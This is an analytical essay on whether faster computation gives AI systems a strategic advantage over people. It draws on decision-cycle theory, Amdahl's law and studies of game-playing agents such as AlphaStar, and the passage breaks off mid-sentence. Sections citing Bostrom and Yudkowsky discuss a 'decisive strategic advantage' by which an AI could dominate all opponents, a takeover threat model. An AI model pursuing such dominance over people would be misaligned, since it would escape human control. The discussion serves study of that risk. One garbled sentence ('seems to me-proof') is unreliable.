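# How computational speed translates into strategic advantage against human opponents

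## What computational speed is and what is claimed for it

Computational speed is the rate at which a machine takes in information, processes it and produces a response. Machines have long been faster than people at narrow tasks such as long multiplication. This speed could give a machine a strategic advantage when it competes against people with different goals, whether in a game, a market, a computer network or a war. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect speed to do much to decide such conflicts. Others doubt that machines' lead is as large as it looks, or that it extends to the parts of a conflict that matter.

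### Three kinds of speed

The word "fast" covers at least three properties. *Latency* is the time between an event and the system's response to it. *Serial speed* is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another. A cook has to mix batter before baking it, however many assistants are helping. *Throughput* is how much work a system completes per unit of time, counting all work done in parallel, such as the number of cakes a bakery makes in a day.

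A second oven doubles a bakery's throughput but doesn't bake any one cake faster. The speed of an AI system can likewise mean its throughput, which is its total output per second, or its serial speed, which is how fast it produces a single response. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Nvidia figures that TechPowerUp reproduces, a one-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Hopper chips generates 180,000 tokens a second when it serves as many users as it can, but at most 225 a second for any one user. Either number could be called the system's speed, though the first is 800 times the second. Nvidia plots them on separate axes and puts the gain from Hopper to its later Blackwell Ultra system at tenfold per user and fivefold per megawatt. It then multiplies the two and advertises a fiftyfold gain, which measures neither serial speed nor throughput.

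None of the three measures the quality of the thinking. A system may produce a bad plan in a second, and with enough throughput it may produce a thousand bad plans in that second.

### The claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name, speed superintelligence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry on the term, *Speed superintelligence*, gives Bostrom's definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Such a system need not have better ideas than a person, as long as it has the same ideas sooner. Bostrom distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares a baker who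 bakes a cake faster with one who bakes more cakes or better ones.

The guide also explains why serial speed is worth more than the same amount of throughput. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. A single fast worker can match a team by doing the parts of a divided job in turn, but a team cannot match the fast worker on a job whose steps depend on one another.

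Bostrom's reasons for expecting such machines begin with hardware. In the passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints from the book, he puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 firings a second (200 Hz) and a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), a ratio of ten million. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light in an optical link travels at 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times faster. The first ratio bears on serial speed and the second on latency inside the system. Bostrom adds that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred operations in sequence, so it has to rely on doing many things at once. Many important algorithms do not divide up that way. These figures describe components, and Bostrom does not infer in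 this passage that a machine would think ten million times faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, come closer to a figure for thought. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times. They then give most of the lead away. Suppose that imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations, each waiting for the one before:

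10⁹ operations per second ÷ 10³ operations per firing = 10⁶ firings per second

That still makes the machine 10,000 times faster than a person, whose neurons fire a hundred times per second. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an estimate of what physics permits, not a forecast. They leave out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. They find no scientific consensus on that work, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further sequential steps.

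### Clock rates and thinking rates

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil rejects the comparison of frequencies. The clock of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about once a nanosecond, but no useful piece of work finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A language model's basic operation is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

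A model of that time had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to wait for earlier ones. From there the sum is short:

100 microseconds × 200 serial steps = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so adding chips to work on other requests does not speed up this one. At the A100's clock rate, 20 milliseconds is about 28 million clock cycles. Using a ratio of clock rates to compare speeds means treating each of those cycles as useful by itself.

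So far the objection seems to me-proof against anyone who reads thinking speed off a data sheet.

 A clock rate by itself gives no thinking rate.

Erdil's second argument is weaker. He takes a common estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one Nvidia H100 chip. A model uses between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so that much computation could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that throughput is the better comparison. One commenter objected that the estimate measures the brain's internal computation, not its output. That seems right where opponents are concerned, since nobody writes a thousand words a second. Erdil replied that AI can think faster than people, but that the models of the day did not when the quality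 of their thinking was taken into account.

Even by his own figures, the machine is faster. Two hundred serial steps in 20 milliseconds is 10,000 steps a second, 50 times Bostrom's figure of 200 for a neuron. The comparison is rough, because computing a network layer and firing a neuron are different amounts of work.

The rate of 50 tokens a second is not a physical limit. If each multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 steps per token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would produce about 1,100 tokens a second. But running this fast would leave most of the chip's capacity idle and reduce total throughput, which operators who pay for the chips usually prefer to serial speed.

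Special hardware changes that tradeoff. A commenter on Erdil's post imagined a separate circuit for every connection in a model with 175 billion of them. This would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and might run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil pointed out that the time light takes to cross a single chip that large would limit its speed. The commenter then proposed thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but neither design was built.

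On ordinary GPUs, a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in separate memory chips and must cross to the processor again and again. Splitting the model over more GPUs helps only up to a point, because the chips have to synchronize after every layer. The chip-maker Cerebras (2026) makes one chip out of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights beside the circuits that use them. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips, up to 14 times the standard rate. The standard and Ultrafast services use the same weights.

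Ordinary GPUs have also exceeded Erdil's figure. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) passed 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-weight model. MPost's *Inception Labs Launches Mercury 2* describes a model that drafts many tokens together instead of one at a time, then refines them over a few rounds, also at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

### How fast leading models run

Most users get slower speeds. The table compares speeds that Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* recorded in autumn 2026, and OpenAI's figure for its fast service, with rough everyday rates for people. It converts tokens to words at 750,000 words per million tokens, the rate given in LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*.

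| | Tokens per second | Words per second (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing quickly | – | 1 |
| Person speaking | – | 2.5 |
| Person reading silently | – | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 560 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 1,190 |

By this conversion, 50 tokens a second is about nine times human reading speed, though Erdil called it "not too far from human reading speed". The three leading models write 12 to 18 times as fast as a person reads, and the Ultrafast service writes up to 140 times as fast. These leads are large but far below 10,000 times.

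A model that generates text quickly can still be slow to answer, because leading models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. In Artificial Analysis' measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 took 627 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting and 11 seconds at its lowest. Its score on the firm's intelligence index was 59 at the highest setting and 35 at the lowest, though it generated a similar number of tokens per second at both. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 43 to 57 as the wait grew from under 3 seconds to nearly 6 minutes. A person who already knows the answer to a question will often reply before the model does.

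Among different models, too, the faster ones tend to be weaker. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both exceed 400 tokens a second and score 14 and 12, against 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The new fast services avoid this loss of quality but charge more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price, and International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* reports a mode of GPT-6 Astra that runs up to eight times faster than standard. Xiaomi, which charged three times the price for about ten times the speed, argues that speed can even improve quality, because a model can follow and check dozens of lines of reasoning in the time one answer used to take. This works where the model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

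For a contest, the most useful measure of speed is the time a system needs to finish the same task to the same standard. Cerebras found that Ultrafast produced tokens up to 14 times faster than the standard service, but completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster and exam questions 6.9 times faster. The task gains are smaller because 14 is a peak figure and because tasks include steps, such as running a program or fetching a file, that a faster model does not shorten.

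### Winning a contest, gaining an advantage, controlling an outcome

A system can have a large lead in finishing tasks without having an advantage, which exists only between parties whose aims conflict. A *strategic advantage* is a lead that raises a party's chance of getting its way across a whole conflict, not only in one contest. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all opponents together. The second term is also Bostrom's, and he uses it for a lead sufficient to dominate the world completely.

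In a lawsuit, a side with a machine that drafts any document overnight may win a motion because its opponent had too little time to prepare a reply. That side has won a contest, but the win may be worth nothing if the motion was minor. If the machine keeps up a stream of filings until the opponent runs short of money and lawyers, its owner gains a strategic advantage, because every later stage of the case starts from a better position. The owner still does not control the outcome, since the judge sets the calendar and decides the case, the opponent may find new funds, and a higher court may reverse the judgment. Control would require a lead that held up whatever any of them chose to do.

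Yudkowsky and Soares write that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may suffice for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples with relatively small leads in technology and planning. But the conquistadors' lead was not mainly in speed, so the example doesn't show whether faster thinking alone would have worked as well.

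## How faster decisions shorten the decision cycle, and where the gain stops

In a *decision cycle*, a competitor finds out what is happening, chooses a response, carries it out and sees the result, then starts again. Faster computation mainly shortens the time spent choosing. How much this helps depends on how long the other steps take and how long the opportunity lasts.

### Boyd's loop

The best-known account of the decision cycle comes from John Boyd, a United States Air Force pilot and colonel who developed it in the 1970s. Boyd divided the cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which give the OODA loop its name. Orienting means making sense of new information by fitting it into a picture of the situation. Boyd advised operating "inside" the opponent's loop, which roughly means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the last change. The opponent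 then keeps acting on an outdated picture and grows more confused with each round.

The popular rule that the shorter loop always wins is an oversimplification, according to INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research. In his briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987), Boyd calls orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Someone who has misread a situation looks in the wrong places and misinterprets what they find there. The briefing begins by complaining that the American armed forces responded to several failed operations and exercises by buying more sensors, more communications and better computers. Boyd preferred to give officers shared experience so that they would understand one another with few explicit orders, which also saves time because they need to exchange fewer messages.

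Boyd's colleague Chuck Spinney, in *Speed versus Quickness* (2015), describes how the side with the faster loop can lose. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies spent months persuading the Germans that the invasion would come near Calais. They invented an army under General Patton, with fake radio traffic, and could check whether the deception was working by reading coded German messages. Spinney thinks the German units on the ground had faster loops than the Allied ones. But Hitler and the high command held back their tank reserves until the Allies had secured a beachhead. The Germans' speed later helped them get many of their troops out before the Allies could surround them.

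Spinney uses "quick" only for the side that controls the pace of events, so he credits the Allies with the quicker loop even though theirs took longer. By that definition the quicker side can hardly lose, which makes the theory hard to test. We can still make the narrower claim that a fast cycle produces wrong actions sooner if it starts from a false picture of the situation.

### What a faster decision saves

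Even with a correct picture, there is a limit to what faster deciding can gain. If the stages follow one another, then

cycle time = sensing + deciding + acting

Suppose an organization needs 10 minutes to sense a change, 60 to decide what to do and 50 to do it. It then buys a machine that decides 100 times faster and just as well:

before: 10 + 60 + 50 = 120 minutes

after: 10 + 0.6 + 50 = 60.6 minutes

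The hundredfold improvement in decision speed makes the whole cycle about twice as fast. Even if the machine decided instantly, sensing and acting would still take 60 minutes, so faster decisions cannot make the cycle more than 120 ÷ 60 = 2 times as fast.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. Programmers use it to work out how much a program gains when extra processors speed up only part of it. If deciding takes up a share *p* of the cycle and becomes *k* times faster, the gain for the whole cycle is

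gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

| Share of the cycle spent deciding | Gain if deciding is 10 times faster | Gain if 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The same machine can therefore shorten one owner's decision cycle much more than another's. Faster decisions can shorten the cycle only a little when trucks or officials have to carry them out. If sensing and acting also happen inside computers, deciding may take up nearly the whole cycle, in which case most of the gain in decision speed carries over to the cycle as a whole.

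Each tenfold speedup in deciding also saves less time than the one before. In the example, the first saves 54 minutes, the second 5.4 minutes and the third 32 seconds. By then, halving the time spent acting would help far more, saving 25 minutes.

In Amdahl's law, the stages are fixed, but a party can sometimes rearrange them. For example, it can begin deciding before it has finished sensing, as people do when they work out a reply while someone else is still talking. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a voice assistant that starts looking up the forecast when it hears "the weather in Denver", without waiting for the end of the sentence. In a live test of 20 conversations, thinking while the user or the assistant was speaking cut the average wait for a reply by 19%, and by 49% on requests where the important words came early.

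### The window

A shorter cycle changes the result of a contest only if the time saved makes a difference to what a party can still do. The *window* is the time during which an action can still affect the outcome. For a single opportunity, speed decides when

fast party's cycle ≤ window < slow party's cycle

Suppose the organization with the new machine, whose cycle takes 60.6 minutes, faces a rival that still needs 120. If an opportunity lasts 90 minutes, only the faster side can use it. Both sides can use one that lasts three hours, and neither can use one that lasts 45 minutes, because sensing and acting alone take an hour. The hundredfold improvement therefore matters only for opportunities that last between 60.6 and 120 minutes. Deciding instantly would add only those that last between 60 and 60.6 minutes.

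Two things complicate this. First, most conflicts offer more than one opportunity. Over eight hours, the faster side completes seven full cycles to its rival's four, so it has more chances to correct its mistakes. Second, when both sides want the same prize, whoever acts first takes the opportunity away from the other, so a tiny lead can be enough, as in financial markets.

The voice assistant is a measured example of the window condition, though it has no opponent. It can hide its thinking time only if it finishes thinking before the speech ends. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small, fast model did this 88% of the time, and a slower model with more than twice as many parameters (weights) did it 52% of the time. The thinking almost never finished in time on ordinary processors that produced fewer than about 85 tokens a second.

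### Speed against quality

The hundredfold machine in the example decided as well as the people it replaced. In practice a designer often has to pay for speed with worse decisions. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, measured this exchange with language models in a fighting game and a simulated stock market. They define the reward for an agent, meaning a model that takes actions, as

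*r* = Σₜ *R*(*a*ₜ₊Δₜ | *E*ₜ₊Δₜ)

The agent observes its surroundings at time *t* and takes Δₜ to respond, so its action *a* arrives at *t* + Δₜ. The reward *R* depends on the state *E* of the surroundings at that later moment, and the total *r* is the sum of the rewards for all the actions. The formula doesn't penalize slowness itself, so a late action gets the same reward as a prompt one if nothing has changed in the meantime.

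Kang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Smaller models respond sooner but make worse decisions. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits has the same effect, because the arithmetic becomes faster but less precise. A method called FPX allowed finer adjustments to this tradeoff. It measured how much error each layer of a model would have at 4 bits, moved the layers with the least error to 4 bits and left the rest at 8.

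In the fighting game Street Fighter, the best configuration was a model with 3 billion parameters that responded in about 195 milliseconds. A 7-billion model that took 354 milliseconds did worse, and so did a 1.5-billion model that took 142. The next table gives the results of fights between the 3-billion model, at various levels of compression, and an uncompressed copy of itself that took about 350 milliseconds to respond.

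| Layers at 4 bits | Latency (milliseconds) | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 | 80% |
| 40% | 192 | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 | 0% |

Each pair of models played 40 matches, so the difference between 72.5% and 80% is three matches, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The sharp drop below the peak is too large to be chance. A character needs about 200 milliseconds to complete a move, so responding sooner than that brings no benefit and further reduces quality.

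In trading, a larger and slower model did best. The best configuration had 14 billion parameters and 20% of its layers at 4 bits. It responded in 713 milliseconds and earned 26.52% in a day. The 8-bit version took 801 milliseconds and earned 23.14%, and the 16-bit version took 1,302 milliseconds and earned 17.20%. Models with 7 billion parameters lost money, and compressing them from 16 bits to 8 made them faster but increased their losses from 3.28% to 12.94%.

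The win rate was as high as 80%, in a match where equal players would each win half, and the daily yield was 26.52%, 3.4 percentage points above that of the 8-bit model. The abstract incorrectly reports both figures as improvements.

The trading result also deserves somewhat less weight because Kang and colleagues built a reward for speed into the simulator, which ranks agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. The prices came from two stocks on one day. The simulation can show how much quality a model can lose before a given reward for speed no longer makes up for the loss, but it can't show that real markets reward speed this way.

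### Slowing one player down

Changing a model's size or precision affects both its speed and its judgment. An informal experiment changed only the speed, using StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies without taking turns. The experimenter added delays to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which needed about 6 seconds per response. The longest delay was five times that. The model played against the game's weakest built-in computer opponent.

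| Added delay | None | 100% | 200% | 300% | 400% | 500% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per response | 6 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 31 | 37 |
| Games won out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The model won one fewer game when its response time was tripled, and lost the other nine when that time was doubled again. This is what we would expect if most situations in the game allowed about half a minute to respond. The model could queue several orders, which probably helped at the shorter delays. In a losing game, it correctly described the enemy's ground attack and listed sensible buildings to put up, but its base was falling faster than it could send new orders.

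With ten games per condition, only the broad pattern in the results is reliable. Ten wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate as low as 69%, and seven out of ten with anything from 35% to 93%. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

A more interesting objection is that nobody had trained the model to play slowly. A good slow player would use a different strategy, building defenses that fire without orders and focusing more on the economy. A model that learned its habits under other conditions will play worse at low speed than it could if trained for it.

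In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the arcade games Frogger and Snake at different speeds. The game moved on after every 400 tokens the model produced at the slowest setting, and after every 50 at the fastest. At the fastest setting, models trained in a game that waited for them lost at least 97% of their reward, while those trained with a running clock that gradually sped up lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones.

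So the objection is largely right about the size of the effect. Most of an untrained model's apparent loss from slowness may instead come from inexperience. But some loss remains after training, and these games had no opponent who could exploit it.

### Current models against a running clock

The leading models reason at length before they act, so they are often the slower side in a real-time contest. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games whose clocks they could slow or stop. In one game, the player has to type a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games at each speed.

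| Speed of the game | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Pausing the game raised the score from 9% to 75%, so most of the failures at normal speed came from the delay, not the difficulty of the tasks. One of the two researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 out of 20 at normal speed.

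Slowing a game sixteenfold helps a model about as much as responding sixteen times sooner would, so the table also suggests what faster hardware would do. If Astra's fast mode shortened the whole response eightfold, the model might solve between 17% and 48% of the tasks. Low reasoning effort barely helped at normal speed (8%) and lowered performance in the paused games (58%).

A running clock can also reverse which of two models does better. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of possible actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused. With the clock running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, and Jev averaged 13.51. The best of the 13 models with the clock running took 0.82 seconds per response and scored 16.62, while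 the fastest took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42.

People still have a shorter decision cycle than AI models in games of this kind. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models and 27 people recruited online on 50 tasks. In games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72% of attempts and the best model in 31.7%. But on web tasks, such as winning an auction before bidding closed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in 7.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models took in the detailed instructions more efficiently, while people may have needed time to understand unfamiliar rules. In Boyd's terms, the models had the advantage in orientation. Regular users of such websites would presumably have done better than these participants.

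More reasoning can help or hurt, depending on whether the task pauses while the model thinks. In the same tests, higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42% to 58% when the tasks paused, but lowered it from 16% to 8% when they kept running.

One way to ease the tradeoff between speed and planning is to run a fast process and a slow one together. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three simple games, scored from 0 to 1. The score of a model that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the clock sped up. A model that reacted at once kept up with the clock, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. When a fast model could read a slow model's unfinished reasoning, the pair's score fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and 0.50 on hard games.

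Another way is to do the slow thinking beforehand. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write programs, its success rate across all the games at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. One program found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, and it played without consulting the slower model.

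## Reaction time and action rate: video games with and without human limits

Language models that stop to reason tend to lose to people in fast games, but programs trained for a single game can respond within one video frame and issue several times as many commands as a professional player. When such a program wins, it may have played better or only faster. In 2018 and 2019, several research groups tried to separate skill from speed by limiting their programs or deliberately impairing them.

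Reaction time is the gamer's term for latency. Action rate, usually counted in actions per minute, is a form of throughput. Limiting one does not limit the other, since a player can respond to every event a quarter of a second late and still issue thirty commands a second. Neither limit affects precision, such as how often a shot hits.

### Quake III: quicker shots and better aim

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player who is hit, or "tagged", by an opponent goes back to base without the flag. The agents learned over about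 450,000 games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They saw only a coarse picture of the screen, and the maps changed from game to game so that the agents could not memorize a layout.

Forty people with experience of such games played with and against the agents. A team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two people.

The agents were much faster at close range. They fired an average of 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into their sights, while people took 559. Counting only shots that hit, the times were 233 and 627 milliseconds. The agents hit with 80% of their shots and people with 48%. But the strong human players did not respond measurably faster than the average ones, so their strength must have come from something else.

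To see how much the agents depended on these advantages, Jaderberg and colleagues interfered with the agents' shooting and had them play against the game's built-in computer opponents. With their accuracy cut to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, though their average lead in flags was about the same. The interference also lengthened the average time to a successful tag. The win rate held steady for times up to 375 milliseconds but fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds.

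An agent whose shots fail takes longer to score a hit, but it still sees and turns as quickly as before, so these two figures are not added reaction delays. Even 448 milliseconds is well short of the 627 that people needed, and the opponents were scripted programs of moderate strength. The agents evidently had some speed to spare against weak opponents. How they would have done against people if limited to fully human speed remains unknown.

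Two professional game testers spent six hours on one fixed, complex map, studying the routes the agents used most and drawing their own maps. They then consistently beat the agents, which were playing at their normal speed, by avoiding those routes and talking to each other throughout. When the map changed each time, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. Knowledge of the opponent could outweigh speed, but the testers needed a fixed map and several hours of study to gain it.

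### Super Smash Bros. Melee: predicting the present

Melee, a fighting game from 2001, gives players less time to think. It draws 60 frames a second, so a program with no delay can respond in 17 milliseconds, while an average person takes about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames. With that speed advantage, programs trained with fairly standard reinforcement learning had already beaten professionals. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) removed most of the advantage.

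Researchers put each action the agent chose at the back of a queue, and the game carried out the action at the front, so every action took effect a fixed number of steps late. Performance dropped sharply as the delay grew, both in Super Smash Bros. Melee and in most of the six Atari games they tried.

A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing the situation in which it will take effect. A Melee character has more than three hundred possible states, such as jumping, stunned or halfway through an attack, and an action that works in one may be useless in another. The agent also has to account for its own actions still in the queue. With *A* possible actions and a delay of *d* steps, the queue can hold *A*ᵈ different sequences, or 729 million for thirty actions and a delay of six steps.

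People have the same problem, and the brain seems to deal with it by prediction. We see a moving ball roughly where it is by now, not where it was when the light reached the eye, which helps us return a tennis serve with slow muscles. Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a similar ability. They trained a network *P* to predict the next state of the game from the current state and an action, then applied it repeatedly:

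*ŝ*₀ = the last state the agent has seen

*ŝ*ᵢ₊₁ = *P*(*ŝ*ᵢ, the next action in the queue)

After *d* rounds, the agent has worked through the whole queue and has an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect. It chooses the action based on that estimate.

Firoiu and colleagues tested agents with and without prediction against Professor Pro, then ranked first in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

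| Delay | Prediction | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | No | 0 | 6 |
| 200 milliseconds | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| 233 milliseconds | Yes | 2 | 5 |

With so few games, this difference could be due to chance. Matches between agents provide better evidence that prediction helps. Agents that predicted across the whole delay clearly beat those that predicted across half of it or did not predict at all.

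Prediction takes computing time, and at a delay of 300 milliseconds the agent could no longer keep up with the game. The network also modeled the opponent as part of the environment. It could learn where a falling character would land, but an opponent's new choice during those 200 milliseconds is much harder to predict.

Even with prediction, the delayed agents lost ten of their fifteen games, although they acted 1,800 times a minute. Top players of StarCraft, a game known for fast play, rarely exceed 400. Much of the earlier programs' superiority over people in Melee therefore seems to have come from faster reactions. Firoiu and colleagues still expected further work to produce superhuman agents with human reaction times.

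### Blade & Soul: attacking without a pause

In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oh, Rho and colleagues built agents for the duels in Blade & Soul, an online game from their employer, NCSOFT. They delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time they report for the game's professionals.

Three agents trained with different rewards. The aggressive one lost points for every moment that passed and for keeping its distance. The defensive one had neither penalty and gained more from protecting its own health than from reducing the opponent's. The balanced one had small penalties. The agents played against five professionals, three of whom they faced at the game's 2018 world championship. Each agent also played 1,000 games against a baseline program that had trained only against earlier versions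 of itself.

| Style | Games won and lost against professionals | Win rate against professionals | Win rate against the baseline program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11–1 | 92% | 59.5% |
| Defensive | 5–5 | 50% | 63.2% |
| Balanced | 5–7 | 42% | 63.8% |

All three agents had the same delay, so reaction time cannot explain why the aggressive agent did so much better against people. It had the lowest win rate against the baseline program, so it was not simply the best player either.

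The professionals explained in interviews that people often need a short break between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never gave them one. A program needs no breaks, so constant attack gains little against it. The delay limited how soon the agent could respond to each event, but the agent could keep choosing actions ten times a second for the whole fight. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 34 games against people, and the testers chose how often to play each agent. But the contrast between human and machine opponents suggests that a steady pace can be an advantage even without faster reactions.

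### StarCraft II: the dispute over AlphaStar

The best-known dispute about speed concerns AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals. It could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its units, while a person has to move the view around to see more than one screenful. It could also perform up to 600 actions a minute in bursts. It then lost a live match to a professional who exploited a weakness in its strategy.

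Critics attributed AlphaStar's victories to its bursts of rapid action. A reader's comment on Young's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* relays the argument of one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen. AlphaStar was on average about as fast as Serral, whom Pietikäinen considered the fastest player in the world, but during battles it reached two or three times Serral's rate. It could therefore attack uphill through a narrow passage with a badly chosen army and still win.

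An average action rate can hide short bursts of speed. Suppose two players each take 2,000 actions in a ten-minute game, an average of 200 a minute. One keeps a steady pace. The other acts 150 times a minute for nine and a half minutes and 1,150 times a minute during the 30 seconds of the deciding battle. In those 30 seconds, the second player takes 575 actions and the first takes 100.

Actions also differ in how much they accomplish. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* lists mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, and camera control as reasons why raw action rates are misleading. A single AlphaStar action can order any selection of its units, however scattered, to an exact target. A person may need several clicks to give the same order, and may misclick. People also press keys repeatedly out of habit, which raises their action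 rate without achieving anything.

A former semi-professional player, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considered the dispute misguided. In his view, skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very fast, so a program that does this faster is the better player. He is right that a slow player cannot be good at StarCraft. But he concedes the critics' factual point that AlphaStar owed much of its success to speed. He also overlooks the difference between deciding quickly and acting quickly because there are no hands to move.

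DeepMind responded in October 2019 with a more restricted version of AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes this version, which had to use a camera view and was limited to about 22 actions in any five seconds, compared with 50 at the earlier peak of 600 a minute. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reports that further limits over longer periods kept the average reasonable. DeepMind worked out the restrictions with the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a co-author of the paper.

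The new version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and won 61 of its last 90 games. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races (the sides a player can choose) and ranked above 99.8% of players. Its opponents did not know whom they were playing and could not study it as the testers had studied the Quake agents. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play.

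They also compared its speed with that of human players, using the game's own count of effective actions per minute. The peak in the next table is the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

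AlphaStar was slightly faster on average than the human players but had lower peaks, the reverse of the pattern critics had complained about. The human peaks may be inflated, though. The highest was 4,166 actions a minute, or 69 a second. No one can act that fast by hand, so the count probably includes commands that repeat while a player holds down a key.

The limit also allowed some bursts. Twenty-two actions in five seconds averages 264 a minute, but a program could take all 22 in the first second, a rate of 1,320 a minute, and then wait.

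### Varying the limit

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits. They measured them in Elo, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score. If one player is rated *D* points above another,

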